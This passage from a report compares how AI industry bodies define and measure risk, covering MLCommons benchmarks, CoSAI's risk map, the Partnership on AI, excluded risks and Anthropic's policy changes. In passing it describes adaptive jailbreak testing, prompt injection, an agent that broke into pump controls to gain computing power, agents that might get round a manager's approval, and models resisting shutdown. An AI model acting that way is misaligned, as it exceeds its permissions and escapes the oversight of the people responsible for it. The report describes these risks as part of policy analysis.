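| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 180 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 181 to 539 |
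| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference rate | 540 to 1,079 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 1,080 or more |

If better small models later bring the reference score down to 1%, the same chatbot giving the same answers will have a ratio of 2 and drop to "Fair". The baselines in companies' frontier AI frameworks also move, and a rival's reckless release can make the next model look less dangerous by comparison. But MLCommons compares chatbots with the safest small models, so another unsafe model on the market does not lower the standard. The grade is still relative, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade does not mean a system is "risk free".

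The overall grade also doesn't reflect how severe the violations are. If all 240 violations were answers to questions about weapons, the chatbot would have given harmful help with 24% of those questions and still be graded "Good" overall. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately. If the reference score for weapons were also 3%, the chatbot's weapons grade would be "Poor", but a buyer who read only the overall grade would miss this. Ghosh and colleagues say future versions may replace the yes-or-no judgement with a gradual scale.

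Another weakness is that the jury flags many harmless answers as violations, because MLCommons designed it to let as few harmful ones through as possible. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to have 120 violations. Most grades would not change much, because the reference system is subject to the same errors. But the limit for "Excellent" is fixed at 0.1%, or 12 answers, so at that error rate even a perfectly safe chatbot would probably exceed it. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system has received an "Excellent" for safety, though real violations may fully explain this.

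### Jailbreaks and agents

The original benchmark does not imitate expert attackers, who would adapt their prompts to the model they are attacking. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study of how much this matters. PRISM Eval, a testing company, used software to improve its prompts repeatedly, and the prompts' success rate could rise from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

MLCommons has since drafted a jailbreak benchmark that uses the same hazards and grades. It measures how a model responds to harmful requests under normal conditions and under attack. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models it tested did worse under attack. MLCommons has withheld the models' names while the benchmark is a draft, so buyers cannot yet use the results to choose between them. Whereas this benchmark tests models, the FMF's jailbreak framework rates how dangerous a particular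 jailbreak is.

Testing answers is a poor fit for agents, which can do damage without writing anything objectionable. MLCommons (2025) asked experts which tests they would want to see before deciding whether to launch an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. That December, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) proposed a series of levels in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, which an agent reaches separately for each kind of task. Their main example is an agent that sells airline tickets.

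| Level | What the agent has to show | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, research grade | It may be able to do the task | It does well on a research benchmark |
| R1, capable | It can do the task | It books a flight to the right airport |
| R2, bounded | It keeps to its task | It refuses to book concert tickets |
| R3, confidential | It protects private information | It does not reveal which flight a customer's former girlfriend is on |
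| R3, controlled | It acts at the user's direction | It asks before charging a stored credit card |
| R3, robust | It copes with unusual situations | It asks whether "Portland" means Maine or Oregon |
| R4, secure | It resists attack and abuse | It ignores an instruction to sell first-class tickets for $1 |
| R5, reliable | It is consistent and helpful | It gives the true reason for a high price |

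The "controlled" level comes closest to loss of control. The agent must get explicit consent before it does anything irreversible or high-stakes, and the user must be able to interrupt, change or veto its actions. McGregor and colleagues are concerned with ordinary product failures, such as an agent that buys a ticket without asking how many bags the customer has. In one invented example, they rate every car-selling agent as controlled because a manager has to approve each deal, whatever the agent's own tendencies. This approach resembles Apollo Research's advice to focus on what people can control directly, but the rating would not reveal whether an agent might try to get round the manager.

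The order of the tests also reflects buyers' needs. MLCommons would test whether users can control an agent only after the agent had been shown to do its task and keep to it, because buyers don't want one that can't. This order saves a great deal of testing, but an agent that is too unreliable to sell tickets may still be able to break into a server, and under this plan MLCommons would never test whether users can control it.

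Little of this existed as a working benchmark in December 2025. McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark for either principle behind the "controlled" level. They had not moved any task beyond R0, although agents that manage vending machines might have been ready. For the three customer-service tasks, they looked at how often an agent succeeded four times in a row. This is a high bar, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds four times in a row only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

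The top level also shows that an agent's correct behaviour depends on whose interests it is supposed to serve. If a customer is willing to pay for a premium ticket but would accept a basic one, the airline's agent passes by booking the premium ticket. McGregor and colleagues plan separate tests for agents that work for the user. The correct behaviour for those agents could be the opposite.

### The Coalition for Secure AI and attacks on AI systems

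The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) says it has more than 45 partner organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines risk from the point of view of a security team protecting an AI system. Its main reference is a risk map that Google donated in September 2025 (CoSAI, 2025).

The map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and links each part to the threats against it and the measures that reduce them, called controls. It also names seven roles, such as model provider and application developer, so that a company can see which controls it is responsible for. It is also meant to give security teams a common vocabulary, because they had been using "prompt injection", "instruction hijacking" and "prompt hacking" for the same trick.

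In November 2025, CoSAI (2025) listed 15 risks on the map. They fall roughly into four groups:

- **Data:** poisoned training data, unauthorised training data, excessive data handling, disclosure of sensitive data, and sensitive facts that a model infers about people.
- **Theft and tampering:** theft of the model, reverse engineering, and tampering with the model's source or its deployment.
- **Hostile inputs:** prompt injection, inputs designed to make a model misjudge what it sees, and floods of requests that make it unavailable.
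- **Outputs and connections:** insecure connected software, insecure model output, and "rogue actions".

CoSAI gives the minimum access an attacker would need for each risk. Data poisoning, for example, requires a position in the supply chain or special privileges, whereas anyone who can type into a chatbot can attempt prompt injection.

CoSAI and the FMF can describe the same event differently. If a criminal group steals a model, CoSAI's map records a breach of confidentiality and the theft of intellectual property, while the FMF is more concerned with what the group will do with a model that no longer has safeguards. Good security helps address both concerns. The two approaches differ more when the group is a paying customer. If it uses a jailbreak to get help with ransomware, this can count as an attack on the model under CoSAI's map. If the model helps without a jailbreak, nobody has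 attacked the AI system, and the map does not cover the harm to a water company whose pumps the ransomware later disables.

An agent's own unwanted actions fall under "rogue actions". CoSAI classifies these as tampering and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than intended), two categories from STRIDE, a scheme Microsoft developed for ordinary software. It also matches them to "excessive agency", an entry on a widely used list of security risks for language models. These labels fit the agent that broke into the pump controls to get more computing power, because it went beyond its permissions, but they don't cover why it did so. An agent that an attacker has hijacked and an agent that developed an unintended aim in training could get the same labels, although their developers would have to fix different things. CoSAI notes that STRIDE misses details specific to AI.

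None of the 15 risks is about whether people can still stop an agent. However, one of the controls limits the permissions of agents and the tools they use, which would also help if people could no longer stop an agent.

CoSAI does not aim to cover every danger. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* said at the 2024 launch that CoSAI would work with the FMF, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons. Several companies belong to more than one of these bodies, so the definitions probably differ more because the bodies divide the work than because they disagree about what is dangerous.

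### The Partnership on AI and types of release

The Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives developers a list of recommended practices based on the type of model and type of release they select. It distinguishes three types of model: specialised ones, such as music generators; general-purpose models and powerful narrow ones; and frontier models. For the type of release, a developer can let the public download the model, offer it through a controlled service, release it for research, or keep it in-house apart from a few outside testers.

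More capable and more widely available models generally get more guidelines. All 22 apply to a frontier model offered through a controlled service. According to the guidance, frontier models should start with restricted access until their developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

The Partnership on AI also defines "frontier" differently from the FMF. The FMF compares a model's performance with that of models already in wide use. The Partnership on AI tells developers to consider whether any of several conditions apply, such as the model greatly exceeding the current state of the art or its provider letting it act directly in the real world. A mediocre model that can book flights might therefore count as frontier. Such a model would have been unusual when the guidance first came out in 2023, but agents are now common.

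The Partnership on AI names several harms that fall outside the FMF's three domains:

- **Bias.** Developers should test models for fairness and look for bias in the training data.
- **Overreliance.** People may trust an AI system more than they should.
- **Synthetic media.** Developers should disclose when realistic images, sound or video are artificial.
- **Treatment of workers.** The people who label data or check a model's answers should earn more than the local living wage and have a way to report problems.
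- **Environmental damage.** Developers should measure and report energy use and carbon emissions.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also gives persuasion as an example of a dangerous capability. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework five months later.

A capability threshold could not catch some of these harms. A developer that underpays its data labelers causes harm while building the model, and the finished model may be safe. Similarly, overreliance requires neither intent nor an especially capable model.

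The companies behind the FMF know about these harms, since staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined people from research institutes and charities in the working group that wrote the guidance, although the text does not represent their employers' views. The guidance sorts risks into malicious uses, societal risks and others, with no separate category for loss of control. It also separates known risks from speculative ones, which nobody has observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly. By that definition, the break-ins of 2026 brought agents exceeding their permissions closer to being a known risk, while a permanent loss of control is still speculative.

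### The AI Alliance and open models

The AI Alliance bases its approach on the benefits of openness rather than a list of dangers. Its founders promised to support open foundation models and to provide benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools. The argument for openness is that outsiders can inspect, test and improve a model they can download.

This works best for faults that many people can find and fix, such as bias in a particular language. It works less well for a model that can help someone make a weapon, because a developer cannot recall the copies after discovering the problem.

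### China's industry commitments

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments that 17 companies had signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI. The companies promised to set up teams to manage risk, test their models before release, protect data, secure their software and hardware, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on frontier safety. The dangers these promises imply, such as leaked data and insecure infrastructure, are closer to those CoSAI focuses on than to the FMF's.

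Like the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu AI also signed, the Chinese commitments call for red-teaming and more openness. The main difference is that at Seoul, companies also agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to withhold any model they could not keep below them. The Chinese commitments contain no equivalent promise, so a company could meet all six and still release such a model.

### The definitions compared

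| Body | What is harmed | Who or what causes the harm | What the body measures | Does loss of control appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The public, on a very large scale | Attackers, or the AI system itself | It sets no common score; its guidance covers what models can do and how well safeguards work | Yes, within advanced autonomous behaviour, but without a definition |
| MLCommons | Users and other people; for agents, also the company that deploys them | Harmful requests, attacks and agents' mistakes | The share of answers that break the rules; for agents, the level they reach | Only as a user's ability to direct and stop an agent |
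| Coalition for Secure AI | The AI system, its data and the people who depend on it | Mainly attackers | Nothing; it matches risks to controls | Not by name; "rogue actions" come closest |
| Partnership on AI | Users, workers, communities and the environment | Malicious users, developers and companies that build on their models | Nothing; it recommends practices for each type of model and release | Not as a separate category |
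| AI Alliance | No single definition | No single definition | It promotes shared tests and tools | Not a founding aim |
| China's AI Industry Alliance | Mainly data, infrastructure and users | Attackers and weak risk management | Nothing; companies promise to test their own models | None of the six promises is specifically about it |

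## Which risks are left out, and why

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has three risk domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Many familiar worries about AI fall outside all three:

- discrimination, as when a model ranks job applicants lower because of their race;
- loss of privacy, as when a model repeats personal details from its training data;
- job loss, as employers replace staff with AI systems;
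- manipulation and disinformation, from personalised propaganda to faked videos;
- emotional dependence on chatbots;
- concentration of power in the few companies or governments that control the best models;
- military use, such as choosing targets in a war;
- slow loss of human influence, as people hand AI systems one decision after another until they have little say left.

Some of the omitted risks resemble those in the FMF's domains. Slow loss of human influence is similar to loss of control, but it can happen without any system escaping or disobeying. Military use fits the usual definition of misuse, but the FMF's misuse domains cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks rather than conventional war.

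The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges "other important AI concerns" when it explains why frontier AI frameworks are so narrow. It doesn't name them or say which of its tests they fail.

### Three excluded risks and the four tests

The table applies the FMF's four tests for putting a risk in a framework to three of the excluded risks.

| Test | Discrimination in hiring | Job loss | Manipulation of voters |
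|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful |
| Severity | Passes if many employers use the model | Passes | Passes if it changes a national election |
| Credibility | Passes | Passes | Passes, on limited evidence |
| Speed or irreversibility | Mostly fails | Fails | Passes |

Discrimination is hard to count as a marginal risk because recruiters and older software already discriminate. A developer can argue that its model only replaces one biased decision-maker with another. The harm is credible. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health algorithm already in use that referred too few Black patients for care. The harm could also be large. If a popular model cost two million people $10,000 a year each in lost pay, the damage would be $20 billion a year. But the damage would build up over many separate decisions, and employers could replace the model once they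 noticed the bias. The people it had rejected would not get those years back, so a strict reader might still consider the harm irreversible.

Job loss fails only the test of speed or irreversibility. It passes the others because older software could not do the work and the route to harm is easy to describe, although the size of the harm is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs such as writing. Economists disagree about what will follow, but it will probably take years, during which workers can retrain and governments can change taxes or benefits. Job loss also fits awkwardly in a frontier AI framework because it can result from a product doing what customers bought it to do, in which case no safeguard could remove the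 harm and leave the product intact.

Of the risks left out, manipulation comes closest to qualifying. An election is very hard to rerun, so the effects of a successful campaign to mislead voters could be irreversible. But it is unclear how much AI adds to the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. If a company compares single messages, a model that only equals a human writer adds nothing. If it compares what a campaign can do with a fixed budget, the model may add a great deal, because it can hold a separate conversation with each of a million voters. The FMF has no rule for choosing between these comparisons.

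### Harms that build up slowly

The FMF requires a harm to be fast *or* irreversible, so a slow harm can still meet this requirement. Suppose officials and managers let AI systems make more and more of their decisions over thirty years, until nobody has the skills to take those decisions back. That harm would meet the requirement because it is irreversible. Concentration of power could meet it for the same reason, if the people who gained power could use it to stop anyone from removing them.

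These two risks are more likely to fail on credibility. Companies look for a way that a particular model ability could lead to a particular disaster. No single model causes a gradual handover of decisions, and no developer could identify a release it should have held back.

The requirement rules out slow harms that people could in principle reverse, however large they grow. A cyberattack that did $30 billion of damage in a day would meet the FMF's figure for severity. A harm that did $3 billion of damage a year for ten years would reach the same total, but would probably not meet the requirement.

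Developers have good reason to treat slow-building harm differently, because courts, regulators and voters have time to respond to it, so the developer does not have to prevent all of it before release. But this only works if somebody measures the harm and can still act on the results. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

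Emotional dependence is a good example. According to the same report, AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. If that share were 1% of 50 million users, that would be 500,000 people. Most of them would suffer much less than the victim of an attack. But by the time researchers had established how much harm the apps did, many more people might have become dependent on them, and companies would have built businesses on that dependence.

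### Wider lists

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a slow, reversible harm can count as a "systemic risk". The three essential characteristics of a systemic risk are that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Speed and difficulty of reversal are only "contributing" characteristics, along with others such as the ability to set off further risks.

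CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first three correspond roughly to the FMF's domains. Harmful manipulation means distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised messages.

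Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples to consider, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health and concentration of power. This requirement is much weaker than the one for the four named risks, because a company can consider an example and conclude that it does not apply. Discrimination might well be left out this way, since small, old models discriminate too and a company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones.

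Companies may still have to report some harms that the risk assessment leaves out. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives a company 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, once it knows its model was involved. A single person's breakdown could therefore require a report, even though it is far below the FMF's severity threshold.

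The International AI Safety Report has a different purpose. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it summarises evidence without recommending policies. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three categories:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
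| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy |

"Systemic" here means that the risk comes from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy, and can arise without an attack or a malfunction. The section on human autonomy comes closest to describing a slow loss of human influence. It covers early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that people tend to trust an AI system's output without checking it properly.

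The 2026 report is also narrower than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say this focus is meant to complement other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) date the panel's preliminary report to July 2026.

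| Risk outside the FMF's domains | EU code of practice | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | An example to consider | Dropped after 2025 |
| Loss of privacy | An example to consider | Dropped after 2025 |
| Job loss | Only through "economic security", an example to consider | A systemic risk |
| Manipulation | Companies must always assess it | A form of malicious use |
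| Emotional dependence | Only through "public mental health", an example to consider | Part of human autonomy |
| Concentration of power | An example to consider | No section of its own |
| Military use | Not among the examples | No section of its own |
| Slow loss of human influence | Not among the examples | Partly, under human autonomy |

Manipulation is the only one of the eight that companies must always assess under the code and that also has its own section in the International AI Safety Report, so it is the strongest candidate for a fourth FMF domain.

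### Google DeepMind and manipulation

One FMF member already treats harmful manipulation as a domain. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the category covers models so persuasive that someone could misuse them to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

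In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if its ability to manipulate people could reasonably be expected to add harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because of that baseline, a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's chatbot is equally manipulative.

Google acknowledges that harm from manipulation would have a "lower velocity" than some other harms, and that society can defend itself. It still includes the risk in its framework, but uses these points to argue against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. It recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A company can evidently include a slower harm without making its framework unworkable.

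Google has also started to measure the risk of manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a group without AI or to one of two groups with it, which differed in how explicit the steering was. The researchers then measured attitudes again, along with behaviour. The group without AI is especially useful because it lets the researchers estimate how much the model adds, which is the test that manipulation is most likely to fail.

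### What AI companies study

Companies' research is another sign of which risks they take seriously. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help classify 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses of AI, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They split credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

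On this measure, companies produced 67 papers about the risky areas, or 4% of their total, and universities produced 217, or 6%. The gap was wider for misinformation, with 8 corporate papers and 53 academic ones. Companies wrote only six papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and neither group had any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies increasingly focused their safety work on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias.

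The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the corporate total, so if all 67 papers were safety research, they would be a little over a quarter of the safety and reliability papers. The universities did only slightly better than the companies, which suggests that commercial motives are not the whole explanation. A keyword search can also miss relevant papers, and outsiders cannot count research that the companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues regard this secrecy as part of the problem, because the companies hold nearly all the data on how people use their products.

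For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers published between 2022 and 2025. The developers treated discrimination and hate speech as a main concern from the start, and paid more attention to cyber and CBRN threats in the last two years. They largely neglected addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let AI do the work. Researchers at leading AI conferences also largely neglected these risks. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to thinking and mental health.

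The two studies seem to disagree about discrimination because they measured different things. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted a topic if a developer discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to reduce the harm. A company can mention bias in every document and still publish less research on it.

Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers came from universities as well as companies. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

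Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers told a language model to place each paper in exactly one class, and defined safety as work on problems such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper on racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics. It is more informative that safety research grew while the definitions stayed the same, and that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found a similar split in vocabulary. Words for catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, while the ethics papers discussed labour and the environment much more.

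Concentration of power gets little attention even from large companies in other industries. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed what the world's 100 largest companies say publicly about AI risk. Discrimination was among the risks they acknowledged most often, but almost none acknowledged the centralisation of power, which experts expect to cause some of the most severe harms by 2030. An industry safety body has particular difficulty with this risk because its members are among the firms that might gain too much power.

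### The case against the "frontier" framing

Critics argue that the word "frontier" draws attention to what the next model might do and away from what existing products are doing. Strauss and colleagues say companies' risk disclosures focus almost entirely on malicious users and ignore commercial uses that may do as much harm. They point to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, cases that involved no attacker and required no advanced capability.

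Strauss and colleagues blame these omissions on commercial incentives and a tradition of thought about existential risk. A company has little reason to publish research that could hurt sales or help someone sue it. People in the existential risk tradition see the model itself as the source of danger and give great weight to unlikely disasters.

Silva and Oduro object more broadly that developers write their frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI harms, and so decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Most frameworks have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro consider racism against Black people catastrophic in its own right, because of its part in slavery and colonialism and the deaths it still causes. They also draw on work that traces the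 AI safety movement's ideas to eugenics. That history may help explain what the movement overlooked, but it does not determine whether an engineered pandemic is a real danger.

People who put extreme risks first argue that a large enough disaster would make other problems irrelevant. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, making this argument about human extinction when an interviewer asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. The argument explains why extinction would be worse than discrimination, but it doesn't justify devoting all work to preventing extinction. How much work prevention deserves also depends on how likely extinction is and how much the extra work would achieve, and a company with thousands of staff can work on both problems.

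The critics' case is strongest if attention to frontier risks displaces other work, but there is little evidence that it does. Safety research has overtaken ethics research, but the number of papers in the field has almost tripled, so both could have grown. When researchers asked developers why they reported less about bias and the environment, the developers mentioned politics, reputation and a lack of good tests. Companies might have neglected these subjects even without frontier AI frameworks.

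### Whether other policies cover the rest

The industry replies that frontier AI frameworks were never meant to cover every risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as an addition to the broader policies that many developers already have. Google DeepMind says that Google's other responsibility and safety practices address risks outside its framework.

A short list of risks also makes strict rules, such as holding back a dangerous model, easier to keep. Nearly every model has some bias, so a rule against releasing biased models would block nearly all of them. A company would soon weaken that rule, and might weaken its rules on weapons too.

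The reply holds only if the broader policies work. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored how thoroughly 186 reports that developers released with their models covered seven kinds of social impact. The scores run from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed account. The table gives the average scores of four FMF members on five of the seven kinds.

| Company | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | Data and moderation labour |
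|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

A score of 1 means the developer mentioned the subject vaguely, and 2 means it gave concrete results without fully explaining how it got them. Sensitive content includes hate speech and violence. The last column covers the pay and conditions of people who label data or review disturbing material.

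Reuel and colleagues also examined 248 sources published after the models came out, most of them by outsiders. Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for the developers' own. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects. Nearly all of those studies therefore had something to report, while a developer's release report got a zero for each subject it left out. The scores also measure how much a company disclosed, not how well it dealt with the problem.

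The decline in reporting over time is harder to justify. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could report them. Scores for bias reporting recovered in the third quarter of 2025 to their highest level since early 2023, but that average covers only 11 models.

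Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another interviewee said companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. The sample is small, but these explanations fit the pattern in the scores.

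The industry's reply is partly right. Developers test for hateful and violent answers, and MLCommons' benchmark also covers hate and privacy. Testers can find these problems by reading a model's output. The reply is much weaker for harms that appear only after months of use, such as emotional dependence, or that happen outside the model, such as poor working conditions. Companies publish little about these harms, and outsiders often cannot study them without data that only the companies have.

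A company could also include more risks without applying the strictest rules to all of them. Silva and Oduro name two developers outside the FMF that do so. Cohere's framework covers discrimination and other harm from ordinary use, and NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Since April 2026, Google's framework has had a lower tier for CBRN and misalignment risks that are significant but not severe. The FMF could recommend a similar tier for some of the risks it leaves out, requiring tests and published results instead of a pause in development.

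## Who writes the definitions and what makes companies follow them

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can recommend that companies cover more risks, but it cannot make them do so. Its definitions start with the companies' own staff. The FMF's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* began a series based on interviews and workshops with safety experts from the member companies. For biology, the FMF regularly meets with experts from inside and outside the companies. These meetings informed three briefs, including the one on biosafety thresholds.

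The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) publishes what its members have in common, but each company keeps its own text. None of the three membership criteria requires a firm to adopt a shared definition, so a member can ignore a threshold it dislikes or later reject one it had accepted. When the FMF introduced its technical reports in 2025, it saw growing agreement on the structure of frameworks but "significant variation" in how companies implemented them.

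In the FMF's latest annual report, four of the six board members had job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Technical staff may write the thresholds, but most board members' jobs involve presenting their company's position to governments.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that language. GovAI explains that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what Anthropic recommends for the industry. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model, but now lists it as an industry recommendation.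 It kept the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic said its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not make a strong case to them while it was unsure itself. It also said that federal action on safety had been slow, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone.

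A promise to pause can also distort how a company applies its definitions. GovAI points out that if crossing a threshold triggers very costly safeguards, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it.

Anthropic's main argument is that the overall risk depends on every developer. Suppose a careful company's models add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's add 0.5. If the careful company pauses, its 0.1 points disappear, but some of its customers and researchers move to the rival. The total rises from 0.6 to 0.7 if the rival's contribution grows to 0.7, but falls to 0.55 if the rival's contribution grows only that far. The argument depends on how much a pause would help the rival, which nobody can measure in advance. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

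GovAI's researchers worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than admitting in a published report that the risk is high. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust.

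In Anthropic's defence, the promise always had an exception. The first version let the company loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover ordinary competition from less careful rivals. GovAI still faults Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits rather than presume it is bad.

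This is a good way to judge a plan, but a commitment is mainly useful if it lasts after it becomes inconvenient. If a company can rewrite its policy at that point, the policy is good evidence of what the company intends now but much weaker evidence of what it will do later. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 though no promise required it to, but it also chose how long the delay would last.

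In the rewrite, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, and gave no reason in the policy. Anthropic did not need the FMF's agreement, although CBRN and cyber threats are two of the FMF's three domains. By July 2026, Anthropic had published five versions of the policy that year.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic's policy now suggests that independent bodies could review companies' safety arguments and enforce standards through voluntary agreements until governments take over. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

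The idea for an AI standards body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Most of the details come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published later that month.

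| Point | Who said it |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI |
| Industry should provide most of the money | Hassabis, as a proposal |
| The name, and a launch by early 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| The companies will go ahead without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| The body's tasks and possible leaders | Unnamed sources |
| How it would enforce its standards | Nobody has set this out |

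According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices and decide which auditors are qualified to check a company's work. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources.

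The companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration. According to the unnamed sources, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

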